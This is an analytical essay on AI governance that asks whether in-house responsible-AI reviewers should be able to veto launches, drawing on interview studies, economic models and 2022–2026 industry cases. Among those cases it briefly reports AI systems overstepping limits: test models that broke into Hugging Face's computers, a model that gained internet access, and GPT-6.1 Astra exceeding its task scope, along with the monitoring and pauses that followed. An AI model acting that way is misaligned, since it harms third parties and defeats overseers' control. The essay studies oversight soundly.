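Research since 2025 has paid more attention to the people whom ethics staff try to influence. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* reports interviews with 25 product managers, including the man who trusted that his colleagues had already approved a tool. Ethics staff tend to treat product managers as the decision-makers, but the interviewees mostly thought that they upheld standards set by senior management and that difficult ethical decisions belonged to someone higher up. An adviser may therefore spend weeks persuading a product manager who does not think the decision is his. Incentives made this problem worse. One interviewee explained that promotions depend on shipping, so stopping people without telling them how to proceed is "just a disaster for the company".

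The study also included a survey of 303 people in product roles. Those whose employer had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, or red teaming. The odds ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference in rates. If 3% of people without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 31% of people with a policy did, roughly ten times the rate. People who reported a commitment from leadership had two to four times the odds of each responsible practice in the survey. These results fit the view that instructions from leadership matter more than persuasion by colleagues, but careful companies may be more likely both to write policies and to test. The answers were self-reported, and Google funded the work.

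For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people about their work and also spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team had written optional templates, step-by-step instructions and training modules, which the data scientists largely ignored. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made her. Another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

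The same researchers then tried a better form of persuasion, using a language model to write short, specific stories about how a system like the reader's own might hurt someone. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm. Because it includes a comparison group, this is the best evidence among these studies that a team can change how engineers think without authority over them. But the result was a longer list of possible harms, and nobody had to delay a launch because of it.

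Even successful cooperation doesn't end the competition for time. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a startup whose governance officer ran a workshop during an already scheduled product-planning session to avoid adding another meeting. Afterwards, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competes with product improvements for limited time and resources. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compared four organisations and found that all had commitments, frameworks and ethics initiatives, but that their ethics functions were more visible than influential, especially under high pressure. The newer studies mostly repeat what Ali's interviewees said in 2022, even though companies now have far more procedures.

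### Why interviews cannot settle the question

Most of these accounts come from people who lost arguments. Someone who failed to stop a launch may blame her lack of authority when the real problem was weak evidence or a poor explanation, and the product manager might remember the same meeting differently. To know who was right, a researcher would have to follow the disputed releases and see what harm they did, which none of these interview studies did.

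The samples are also unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Other studies found people through referrals. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results, because angry former employees may be more willing to talk, while people still inside the worst companies may be the most afraid to.

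A responsible-AI team's successes are harder to see than its failures. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch, so a researcher who collects stories will hear more about the objections that failed. This applies to teams with a veto and perhaps more to advisers, whose best work may be a change that an engineer later thinks of as her own idea.

The most serious gap in the interview evidence concerns the critics' main argument, that a veto leads product groups to avoid reviewers. A reviewer cannot tell an interviewer about a product that nobody showed her. If half of the product groups avoid her because she has a veto, she may still describe good relations with the other half. To detect this, a researcher would need to compare a complete list of the company's releases with her list of reviews.

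More interviews will not fill these gaps. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* found that 106 of 161 studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments.

### Why people may tell less to someone who can stop them

Economists have two explanations for why authority might leave a reviewer with less information. The first, from Aghion and Tirole's model, is that a subordinate has less reason to investigate when his superior keeps the right to decide and often knows enough to use it. Suppose an engineer could spend a week finding out whether a slower voice check would be safer and almost as convenient. If a reviewer is likely to impose her own answer half the time, the week is worth about half as much to him. He will do more of this work if he can act on what he finds.

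But unless he and the reviewer want roughly similar things, he might spend the extra effort looking for reasons to launch.

The second explanation, from Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), concerns a subordinate who knows the answer but can distort it. In an invented example, a product group knows how many hours of testing its voice check needs. The reviewer knows only that the number is between 0 and 100, with every figure equally likely. The group always wants to do ten fewer hours than she would.

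If the group decides, the testing falls ten hours short. If the reviewer decides and trusts the group's figure, the group will understate the hours needed by ten. She can guess that and add ten, but then the group will understate by twenty, and eventually she can learn nothing from an exact figure. The group can still honestly say whether the answer is above or below 70 hours. She then orders 85 hours, the middle of the range from 70 to 100, or 35, the middle of the range from 0 to 70. When the right figure is exactly 70, the group would like 60, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. But the reviewer now misses the right figure by 14.5 hours on average, compared with ten if the group decides, so she would have done better to let it decide.

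If the group instead wants to do 30 hours less than she does, she can't trust anything it says, so she ignores it and orders 50 hours, which misses by 25 on average. That is still better than letting the group decide and falling 30 hours short every time. Dessein found that, in general, a superior should hand over the decision when the disagreement is small compared with her own uncertainty, and keep it when the disagreement is large. He also found that keeping only a veto usually leaves her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme, because the subordinate shapes his proposal to get it approved.

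This is a good argument for advice on ordinary products, but it is weaker for a group three days from its biggest launch of the year, when the conflict may well be extreme. It also assumes that the reviewer cannot check what the product group tells her. Testers who can make 1,000 attempts on the voice check themselves do not have to ask the group how well it works. A right of access to the product, the data and the test systems would therefore let a reviewer with a veto recover much of the information she might otherwise lose. The scientists who had to scrape a product's output did not have that right.

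Reviewers who can only advise also have a credibility problem. A vice president knows that they care more about harm than he does, so he discounts their warnings. Knowing this, they may be tempted to describe a 4% failure rate as a catastrophe, which makes him discount their warnings further. Reviewers who can block the launch don't need to exaggerate, at least to him.

### The aviation reporting system

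On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can suspend or revoke their licences, started a programme for reporting safety incidents. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to someone else, so it paid NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect and analyse the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in 1976.

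Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin attendants write to NASA about what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the writer, and send alerts about hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. Regulations prevent the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually still avoid a fine or suspension. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports in a typical year.

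This is good evidence that the fear of punishment keeps people quiet, because the regulator gave up hearing the reports first in order to learn more. It is less clear whether it matters most that the reports go to a different organisation, that nobody else learns who wrote them, or that the writer gets some protection. Later programmes suggest that the protection may matter more than the use of a different organisation. In the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Programs, an FAA official sits on the committee that reads an airline's reports, together with people from the airline and the union. Employees still report, even though the FAA could punish them, because the parties have agreed to deal with most mistakes without punishment.

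An AI company could copy only part of that promise. Pilots write to NASA after the flight is over, so NASA never has to ground the aircraft in a report. A release reviewer works before the launch. If an engineer tells her in confidence that the voice check fails 4% of the time, she cannot both keep the secret and hold the product. She can promise that the disclosure won't hurt the engineer's pay or promotion, but not that it won't delay the launch, which the engineer may care about most.

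A company can reduce the problem by separating the two jobs, as aviation did. One group could help engineers with half-finished designs and keep those conversations private, while another could decide on releases using its own tests. The first group would still need to report the most severe dangers, as NASA's protection does not cover crimes. The FAA still inspects airlines, investigates violations and revokes licences, so the aviation system does not justify a company in which nobody can refuse a launch.

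### How much hiding a veto can survive

A simple model puts the two effects together. The figures here are invented, and only the way they combine is meant seriously.

Risky releases stopped = share that reach the team × share of those it detects × share of its objections that hold

Suppose 90% of risky releases reach a team that can only advise, because product groups have little to fear from it. The team detects the problem in 80% of those releases, and executives accept 40% of its objections. If the team had a veto, only 60% of risky releases would reach it, but 90% of its objections would be upheld.

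| Design | Reach the team | Detected | Objections that hold | Risky releases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 90% | 80% | 40% | 29% |
| Veto | 60% | 80% | 90% | 43% |
| Veto with a review that nobody can avoid | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |

The team with the veto sees a third fewer risky releases than the advisory team but still stops 50% more. It loses this advantage only when it sees fewer than 40% of risky releases. Product groups can also submit a product but hide its faults, for example by handing over selected test results. If that cuts the veto team's detection rate from 80% to 50%, it stops only 27% of risky releases, slightly fewer than the advisory team.

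If executives accepted 60% of an advisory team's objections instead of 40%, the team would stop 43%, the same share as a team with a veto. Useful tools might achieve this, as they did for the risk managers at one British bank, and so might requiring executives to sign a written override. But the interviews suggest that 90% is a high estimate of how much an adviser sees. If advisers and blockers both see 60%, advice stops only 19%.

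The model also needs to include the sound releases that a team delays by mistake. In a year with 1,000 releases, 100 of them risky, a team might wrongly object to one in ten of the sound releases it sees. It would then delay about 32 sound releases if it could only advise and about 49 if it had a veto. The veto would stop about 14 more risky releases and delay about 16 more sound ones, which is worthwhile if a risky release does at least slightly more damage than a needless delay.

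If only ten of the 1,000 releases are risky, a veto stops one or two more of them than advice does and delays about 18 more sound ones. A risky release would then have to do about 12 times as much damage as a delay to justify the veto. Help with a biological weapon would easily do that much damage, but a photo filter that occasionally offends someone probably would not. This calculation slightly understates the value of advice, because an executive who can reject an objection will sometimes notice that it is mistaken.

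The averages also don't show the difference between large and small launches. A company can hardly hide its main new model from its own reviewers, so perhaps 95% of large launches reach the team under either design, although OpenAI has had releases that missed review. Executives are also least willing to delay these launches. If they accept only 10% of objections, advice stops 8% of the risky launches, while a veto that held just half the time under the same pressure would stop 38%.

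A small feature is much easier than a major launch to relabel or slip into an existing product, and an executive loses little by fixing it. If 30% of risky features reach a team with a veto, the team stops 22% of all risky features, whereas an adviser who sees 90% and has 70% of her objections accepted stops 50%. On these figures, a company would do best to give its team a veto over a few major launches and have the same people advise on everything else, provided that product groups trust them to keep the two roles separate.

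## What happened when reviewers objected to a release

None of the best-documented cases shows a company's own reviewers blocking a major AI launch that its executives were determined to make. Review committees have turned down smaller projects, and a committee of OpenAI's board has delayed two models without meeting resistance. Companies announced most of the big delays of 2026 without saying who had asked for them.

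### Early refusals

In September 2021, Reuters interviewed the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM about work their companies had turned down. A year earlier, a financial firm had wanted Google's cloud business to help it use AI to decide whom to lend money to. After weeks of discussion, Google declined because the software might repeat past discrimination by race and gender. Google also blocked new features for analysing people's emotions, which it feared would be culturally insensitive, and IBM rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system. Microsoft restricted its voice cloner, Custom Neural Voice, as a compromise between helping people with impaired speech and stopping anyone from faking a politician's voice.

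These committees did refuse projects. But Reuters described them as panels of executives and other leaders, so they were not staff reviewers overruling management. The companies also gave up fairly little by refusing. Google lost one client's project, and IBM left the general facial-recognition business in 2020 anyway. The accounts came from people who ran the ethics programmes and had good reason to talk about their successes. They show that a committee can turn down a deal, but are little evidence of whether one could block a company's biggest launch of the year.

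Axon's outside ethics board could only advise. In 2019 it recommended against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Smith said he had meant to start a discussion, not to set a launch date.

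Axon followed the board's advice in 2019 and ignored it in 2022, although the board's formal power had not changed. In 2019 Axon itself doubted that the technology was ready, while in 2022 its chief executive wanted the drone. The resignations, the public criticism of the plan, or both may have caused the pause.

### Google's reviewers and Bard

In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products recommended against releasing Bard, the company's competitor to ChatGPT. They thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, The New York Times reported the following month. Bloomberg reported that a Google employee found Bard's advice on scuba diving likely to cause serious injury or death.

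The reviewers could only advise, and their assessment went first to their director, Jen Gennai. According to the Times's sources, she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this, telling the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the assessment. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that she had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch. Google released Bard that month.

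The two accounts conflict on whether Gennai weakened the warning. Even by her account, calling the launch an experiment took away the reviewers' right to recommend against it. A veto limited to full releases might have failed in the same way. Requiring that the reviewers' own memo reach the leaders making the decision would have helped more, because they could then have read the recommendation and rejected it openly.

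Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. If so, the advisers' objection changed how the company launched the product but did not stop the launch.

### A safety board that nobody asked

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the required approval of the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

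Microsoft first denied that the India tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that small trials had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the DSB had not reviewed the trials beforehand.

Nobody asked the DSB for approval in this case, so there was no refusal to overrule. Its power to refuse was useless against a partner that could start a test without telling it. If Kokotajlo is right about what followed, the board also failed to use its power once it knew about the test. By then, stopping the test would have meant withdrawing a product from people who were already using it, which is harder than withholding approval.

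The India test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Directors can punish an executive for a skipped review, but Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

A second episode came up in 2026 at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked by a lawyer whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré,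 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. An expert on nonprofit boards told the court that directors could not accept such conduct, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, but the expert was answering a hypothetical question and had no role in establishing what happened. Reports conflict on whether the model eventually went to the DSB.

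Altman's reported reply was general. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The jury found for OpenAI on May 18 after deliberating for less than two hours. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) report that the defence had argued Musk sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled Murati.

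Her testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous leak because she was a senior participant speaking under oath, but it is still one person's account of a conversation with a former boss she had come to distrust. If she is right, Altman only had to persuade a colleague that the rule did not apply, so nobody had to overrule the reviewers. A company can guard against this by letting the reviewers decide which releases they cover, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group now does in unclear cases.

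### Two delays by OpenAI's board committee

The clearest case of a body using its power over releases is in testimony from the same trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript and calls it encouraging that the committee could use its powers.

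Kolter also said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had delayed models too. The committee has therefore had more influence than its two formal requests suggest. His answer suggests that, at least in practice, OpenAI waits for the committee to finish its review before releasing a major model, since requests for data would not otherwise have caused delays.

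The names of the two models, the committee's concerns and the length of the delays are not public. The committee took its present form in September 2024, so it probably made the requests in the twenty months before Kolter testified. The lack of pushback is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI stood to lose by waiting. The executives may have accepted the committee's authority even though waiting was expensive, or they may have had unfinished safeguards and wanted more time anyway. Both would fit Kolter's testimony, but only the first would show that the committee can delay a release when waiting is expensive.

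### Adult mode

Advisers had a success in March 2026, when OpenAI indefinitely postponed a version of ChatGPT for erotic conversation. Staff had objected, and advisers had warned that the chatbot could become a "suicide coach", according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). The software meant to keep children out also misjudged users' ages too often. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect people, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which summarised the Financial Times.

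The advisers could not block the product, but investors were worried too, and OpenAI was already giving up side projects to concentrate on its main business. Its executives therefore did not have to choose between caution and profit. The case shows that OpenAI can take advice on a consumer product, but not that the advisers' objections would have been enough by themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

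In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The important decisions were whether to stop the tests and when to resume them. A veto over releases would not have applied, because nobody was about to release the models.

OpenAI's staff had chances to stop the tests. On June 27, employees handling the problem linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After more trouble on July 4, the company made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A team that underestimates a model is unlikely to object to testing it, even if it has the power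 to block the tests.

It is not publicly known whether the SSC heard about the earlier problems or took part in the decision to resume. It could have intervened if it had known, because it oversees the development of models as well as their release. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. It is therefore plausible that nobody told them in time, though Not For Private Gain campaigns for stronger oversight and OpenAI has not given its own account of the committee's part.

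In June, the tests continued because the staff did not think they had to stop them. Since then, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has described a new system that monitors models during training and testing and pages the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This gives ordinary staff more explicit authority to halt work than they have over any release, although research staff, who may want the work to continue, help decide.

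### The August pause and Astra's release

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its next model, Astra. It expanded its testing and slowed development because its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards at that level, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Because of the framework, anyone arguing for the slowdown had to persuade executives only that Astra might have reached the threshold, not that it was too dangerous for the existing safeguards.

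OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The episode is therefore better evidence than the refusals of 2020 that a company will sometimes stop when stopping requires real sacrifices.

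The August 18 statement does not identify who ordered the pause. Staff may have pushed for it. A source told Axios there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after the Hugging Face incident (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). But executives had their own reasons to act, because the company had just had to explain a break-in to its victim and the public. Without that embarrassment, the same internal advice might not have led to a pause.

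OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after the first warning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had added an alignment test, which checks that a model behaves as intended, and models must pass it before staff can use them.

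The SSC reportedly cleared Astra, but neither OpenAI's September 1 announcement nor its safety overview mentions the committee. It is therefore unclear whether the directors asked for changes or approved what the company had already decided. When Astra came out, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second on September 9, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of OpenAI.

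The threshold also leaves room for doubt. It forced OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, but the framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed, and Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising them. OpenAI, which wanted to launch Astra, therefore wrote the test for launching it in the same month it was deciding whether to do so. The safeguards were not necessarily weak. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for the previous model. But outsiders had no preset standard to check that figure against.

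### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the eleven-day pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A pause of that length can disrupt a research schedule, though customers might not notice it.

During that pause, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had also announced, on September 28, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Kobie (2026) wrote in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had failed to stay within the scope of the tasks it was given. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

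Of all the cases at OpenAI, this one looks most like a responsible-AI team stopping a major model. The company had a finished product and a planned October launch, but its own tests found a fault and it did not ship. Jain explained the decision in public, but that does not establish that she made it, or that she could have insisted if Altman had disagreed. It is also uncertain how much the delay harmed OpenAI. The company was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost perhaps weeks of having a newer model on the market. After two months of bad publicity, launching a model known to exceed its instructions might have done more harm.

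### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay.

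An executive made this decision, or at least announced it. It counts against the assumption that only an independent reviewer will hold back a product, because Amodei runs the company that stands to lose sales. It is weaker evidence for relying on executives in general, because Amodei has written about the dangers of AI for years and another chief executive might have decided differently with the same information. A chief executive who pauses releases can also resume them, whereas ending a delay imposed by reviewers would require their agreement.

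The training delay may matter less than it sounds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The pause on releases could hurt Anthropic more, depending on how long the filters take.

### Who did the stopping

The table sorts out who raised the problem and who made the decision, as far as either is public.

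| Case | Who objected | What they could do | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, emotion and face-recognition projects, 2020 | Committees at Google and IBM | Refuse | The committees | Refusal |
| Axon's Taser drone, 2022 | Outside ethics board | Advise or resign | Chief executive | Announcement, then a pause |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Nobody beforehand | The DSB could refuse | Microsoft | Test without review |
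| Google's Bard, 2023 | Two staff reviewers | Advise | Senior leaders | Limited release |
| Two OpenAI models, before May 2026 | SSC | Halt a release | SSC | Two delays |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, March 2026 | Advisers and staff | Advise | OpenAI, with no named person | Indefinite delay |
| Astra, August 2026 | Not public | Invoke a threshold | Not public | Release 27 days after the first warning |
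| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | No release |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Not public | Not public | Chief executive | Delay of at least six weeks |

Staff reviewers clearly objected to Bard and to adult mode, but in both cases they could only advise. Bard got a limited launch, and adult mode was delayed indefinitely. The committees of 2020 and the SSC did have a veto, but the committees were made up of leaders and the SSC belongs to the board. The public cases therefore barely test whether a responsible-AI team should have its own veto, because hardly any team has had one.

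It may not always be possible to say who stopped a release. With GPT-6.1 Astra, testers may have reported the fault, Jain may have recommended against release, and Altman may have agreed within the hour. Each of them could then truthfully say that they stopped it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the testers would have had most of the real authority and Altman all of the formal authority. Outsiders would need a case in which Altman disagreed to find out whether the testers had any power of their own.

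### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Companies choose much of what the public learns. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that the firings of three safety researchers at OpenAI showed that AI companies alone decide what the public hears about their safety incidents. The two SSC delays are an example. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Six months later he answered a similar question in court, and without Musk's lawsuit outsiders would probably still not know about the delays.

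Trial evidence has its own bias, because lawyers choose which episodes to ask about. Musk's side looked for times when Altman had misled people, and OpenAI had an incentive to show that its oversight worked. Neither side was trying to list every objection that reviewers had made.

Leaks can make reviewers seem to win less often than they do, and company announcements can make them seem to win more often. Suppose reviewers make 100 serious objections and executives accept 60. People who lose an argument have more reason to talk to a journalist, so perhaps 25% of the rejected objections leak, but only 5% of the accepted ones. Outsiders hear about ten rejections and three acceptances, and conclude that reviewers win 23% of the time. Now suppose the company starts announcing some of the objections it accepts. The public hears about 30% of those, while only 10% of the rejected ones leak. That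 makes 18 acceptances and four rejections, so reviewers seem to win 82% of the time, although executives still accept 60% of objections.

The public learned of the 2022 and 2023 disputes mostly through leaks, former employees and resignations, and of most of the releases stopped in 2026 from the companies. Reviewers may have gained influence over that period, and the sacrifices of August 2026 suggest that something changed. But part of the apparent improvement may come from companies reporting the later cases themselves.

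The known cases are also a tiny fraction of all reviews. Microsoft alone reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features in a year, while only about a dozen objections and delays are public across the whole industry. The SSC formally delayed two models, but it isn't publicly known how many it reviewed, so those two could be half of the total or one in twenty.

The most useful case would be one in which reviewers blocked a launch that executives badly wanted, and the block held. This may already have happened without becoming public, because the executives would have little reason to publicise losing, and the reviewers would have little reason to boast when they had to work with the same executives on the next launch.

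## Whether a team inside the company can stay independent

A reviewer who refuses a launch usually has to keep working for the people she refused. They set her pay, approve her hires and decide whether her team will exist next year. An independent reviewer would reach the same conclusion about a voice-cloning product whether or not a hospital contract depended on it, and would report that conclusion to her bosses.

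Nobody on a company's payroll is completely independent, but the company can make it easier or harder for the team to answer honestly. Much depends on how easily the company can dismiss the team's leader, whether her boss is also responsible for the product, how much money and staff she has, and whether she can get information that management has not filtered.

### Protection from dismissal

Suppose the head of the team will lose $2 million of unvested shares if she leaves, and she thinks refusing the launch carries a one-in-ten risk of dismissal. Refusing then costs her $200,000 on average, before counting her salary. A speech about candour from the chief executive does little to change that. A contract under which her shares vest if the company dismisses her would remove this cost, but it would need an exception for misconduct, and someone would have to decide when the exception applied.

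A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard that decision can be. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three had done.

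The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail about the objection. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

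Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while warning an outsider about a real danger. AI companies need such rules because attackers can use leaked details of a model's weaknesses. But nearly everything a safety researcher knows is sensitive, so a manager who wants to fire one can probably find a breach. Google gave a similar reason in 2021 when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its ethical-AI team. It said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. She had been looking for evidence of how Google had treated her colleague Timnit Gebru.

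Whoever is right, other employees may become more cautious. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage open disagreement. A colleague who doesn't know which conversation with METR broke the rules may avoid talking to METR at all. OpenAI could reduce that doubt by publishing clearer rules and by requiring the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to hear both sides and approve any dismissal of a safety reviewer. Management could still fire someone who leaked secrets, but it would have to persuade a committee that was not part of the dispute.

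### A boss outside the product group

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made the team responsible for research, testing and forecasting, and asked it to report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI shut the team down at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to studying AI that improves itself. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of an expected stock-market listing.

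An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web in August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Neither disputes that different specialists now lead different parts of the work, so they disagree mainly about whether those specialists still form a team.

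There is a good argument for putting experts beside engineers instead of in a central team. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and its members may know less about a model than those who built it. A biologist who works with the engineers can ask for a change while it is still easy to make. But nobody may be looking at the whole model. If the biologist and the cyber specialist each find the risks in their own field barely acceptable, someone has to decide whether the company should accept both at once. The Safety Advisory Group could do that, provided the specialists' reports are good enough.

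A specialist's independence depends less on where she sits than on who decides her promotion. Saxon, one of the two British banks, had risk managers inside the business as well as a separate central group. If OpenAI's specialists really answer to Jain, they could work closely with engineers without depending on them for promotion. But OpenAI reportedly put research and safety under one executive in July. A dispute between Jain and the research staff might therefore go to that executive, who wants both sides to succeed, including the one that wants to ship.

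OpenAI slowed the development of its Astra model in August, after the reported closure. This is some evidence that people could still restrain the company after the reorganisation, although embarrassment over Hugging Face may have contributed to the slowdown.

Most AI companies do not describe a senior person whose main job is managing risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 75% for having one, and gave G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each for mentioning a related role. Even Anthropic had given the post to its chief science officer, who was closely tied to research.

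### Closures, budgets and staff

A company can end a team's veto without overruling it, by closing the team. OpenAI dissolved two other safety groups in 2024: Superalignment, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, and AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for very capable AI. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team the same year, moving most of the staff to generative AI.

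Some of the companies continued their review work after these closures. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI. Meta's staff could in principle have had more influence once they worked alongside the people building products, but their new managers were responsible for those products, which weakened one of the conditions for independence.

Executives can also keep a team but give it too few resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that much and that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests. The promise was hard to enforce because it had no yearly minimum, so in any given month an executive could say that the team's share would come later.

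Losing staff has a similar effect. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest and about seven after a reorganisation in 2022, according to the newsletter Platformer. In a hypothetical company with 300 launches a year, 30 reviewers could spend about 22 working days on each launch, while seven could spend only about five. If reviewers don't have time to find a fault, they can't raise an objection that someone would need to override.

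If directors approve the team's budget, the executives whose launches the team reviews cannot quietly cut it. The budget should cover computing power as well as salaries, because reviewers who must borrow computers from the product group can run tests only when that group is willing to wait. Setting a quarterly minimum would also make a broken funding promise visible within months.

### Information that management has not filtered

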